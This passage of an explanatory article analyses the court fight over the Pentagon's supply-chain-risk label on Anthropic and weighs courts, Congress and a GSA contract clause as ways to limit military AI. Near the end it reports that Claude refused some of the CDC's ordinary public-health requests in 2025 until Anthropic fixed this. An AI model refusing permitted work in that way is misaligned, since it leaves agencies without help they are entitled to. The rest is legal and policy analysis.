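That worry is reasonable, and testing might not catch every refusal. But every AI company shapes its models through training, so the majority's reading could cover all of them. Which companies the Pentagon excludes would then depend on how much it trusts them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

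In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion. She did not think Congress meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May, Rao had called AI "a fundamental black box", and Henderson was already sharply critical of Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

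### Where the courts really conflict

The two definitions explain only part of the split. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts also reached opposite conclusions on constitutional questions that do not depend on either definition.

On free speech, Lin found that the government had acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority found that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Michael's memorandum cites both the contract limits and Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as reasons. The timing also does not show which reason led the government to act, because Amodei's refusal was itself a public statement.

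Lin had good evidence that the speech mattered. The Pentagon had worked under the same exclusions for two years, and nobody there raised a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news. The government's best reply is that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without the government designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Lin was also judging a wider set of measures than the D.C. Circuit. These included Trump's ban at civilian agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors, which are much harder to explain as a response to a military contract than the exclusion the D.C. Circuit reviewed.

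On notice, Lin held that the Pentagon should have heard Anthropic's answer before acting. The majority thought that the need to move quickly justified acting first, and that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic later made its case and Hegseth rejected it. But the mistake was harmless only if he would have been equally hard to persuade beforehand. In February he had told the public, "This decision is final", so by the time Anthropic could answer, changing his mind would have meant a public retreat.

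Wartime deference to the Pentagon may also have mattered. When the same three judges refused in April to suspend the designation, they weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Where the case stands

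The Pentagon can still bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling blocks the ban at most other agencies and the order against contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and gives an American company less protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups get. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points where Congress's own words suggest a different meaning.

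Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, was among those who urged the court to agree. According to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, the supporters claim that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on November 20 that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have publicly decided on the request since then.

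### Companies as limit-setters

The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Anthropic in court, but it has also argued that people's privacy should not depend on contract talks between the government and a few powerful companies. A company can change its policies or owners without a public vote.

The OpenAI agreement shows another weakness, which is that the government can ask another company if one refuses. If five companies could do a job and each independently had a 70% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 17% of the time. An agency can also download an open model and run it on its own computers, usually with few or no restrictions.

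Companies are still useful because they know their products and can act early. The public learned from Anthropic's refusal that the Pentagon wanted the option of using Claude in ways the company considered unsafe. If the government can label a supplier a security risk for refusing, the next supplier may give in quietly, and voters will learn less about what their government wants to do.

### The executive and the courts

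The executive has the best claim to run military operations. It knows the threats and can write detailed rules quickly, but it can drop them just as quickly, as Trump did with Biden's 2024 limits on national security AI. It also has an interest in interpreting its own powers broadly. Voters can remove a president, but that does little to check a secret programme.

Courts are more independent, but they were slow here even on an urgent schedule. The D.C. Circuit ruled 210 days after Hegseth's announcement, and the case is not over. The two courts decided how the government may treat a company that objects to some uses of its AI. Neither had to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave the Pentagon free to use another company's model for both, within existing law.

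### Congress and the procurement clause

After a public debate, Congress could set limits that bind every agency and supplier, and voters could remove legislators if they disliked the result. This would largely answer the Pentagon's objection to letting private companies veto government uses and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to relying on private companies for protection.

| Measure | Main effect | Status |
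|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act, from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat | Human authorisation for killing by autonomous weapons, and no military AI for mass surveillance of Americans or nuclear launch | Introduced in March 2026, not law |
| Coons and Reed's bill | Testing and human control of weapons, with bans on AI for nuclear decisions and mass surveillance of Americans | Introduced in June 2026, not law |
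| Defence authorisation act for 2025 | Yearly reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons, and a policy of keeping human action in nuclear decisions | In force |
| Defence authorisation bill for 2027 | Could carry new limits | Under negotiation in mid-November |
| General Services Administration (GSA) draft clause | AI suppliers must allow any lawful government purpose | Published in March 2026, left out of that spring's contract update |

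The two bills lapse on January 3, when the new Congress begins, unless lawmakers pass them or add their terms to the defence bill. Their sponsors could reintroduce them. The reports required by the 2025 act help Congress supervise the Pentagon but do not stop it from approving a weapon.

Good limits will be hard to write. A ban on "mass surveillance" must specify the number of people, the method or the purpose it covers, or officials will argue that a search of 50,000 people does not count. A rule that a human must authorise every killing could leave a base defenceless against a swarm attack, unless it exempts responses to incoming attacks. Congress can debate such exceptions in public and revise them after seeing how they work, which is harder to do in a supplier's contract.

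The GSA buys goods and services for much of the federal government. Its draft clause would extend "any lawful use" to civilian agencies that buy AI through its main contracts, and would stop suppliers' systems from refusing tasks because of the supplier's own policies. One practical argument for the clause is that a public health agency should be able to study a disease without its AI system refusing to help. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

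But the clause would also remove a supplier's limits where Congress has set none. A company selling a model to a benefits office could no longer require human review before the model rejects a claim, unless the law already required it. Congress could avoid this by passing legal limits first and then letting agencies insist on any use that remains lawful.
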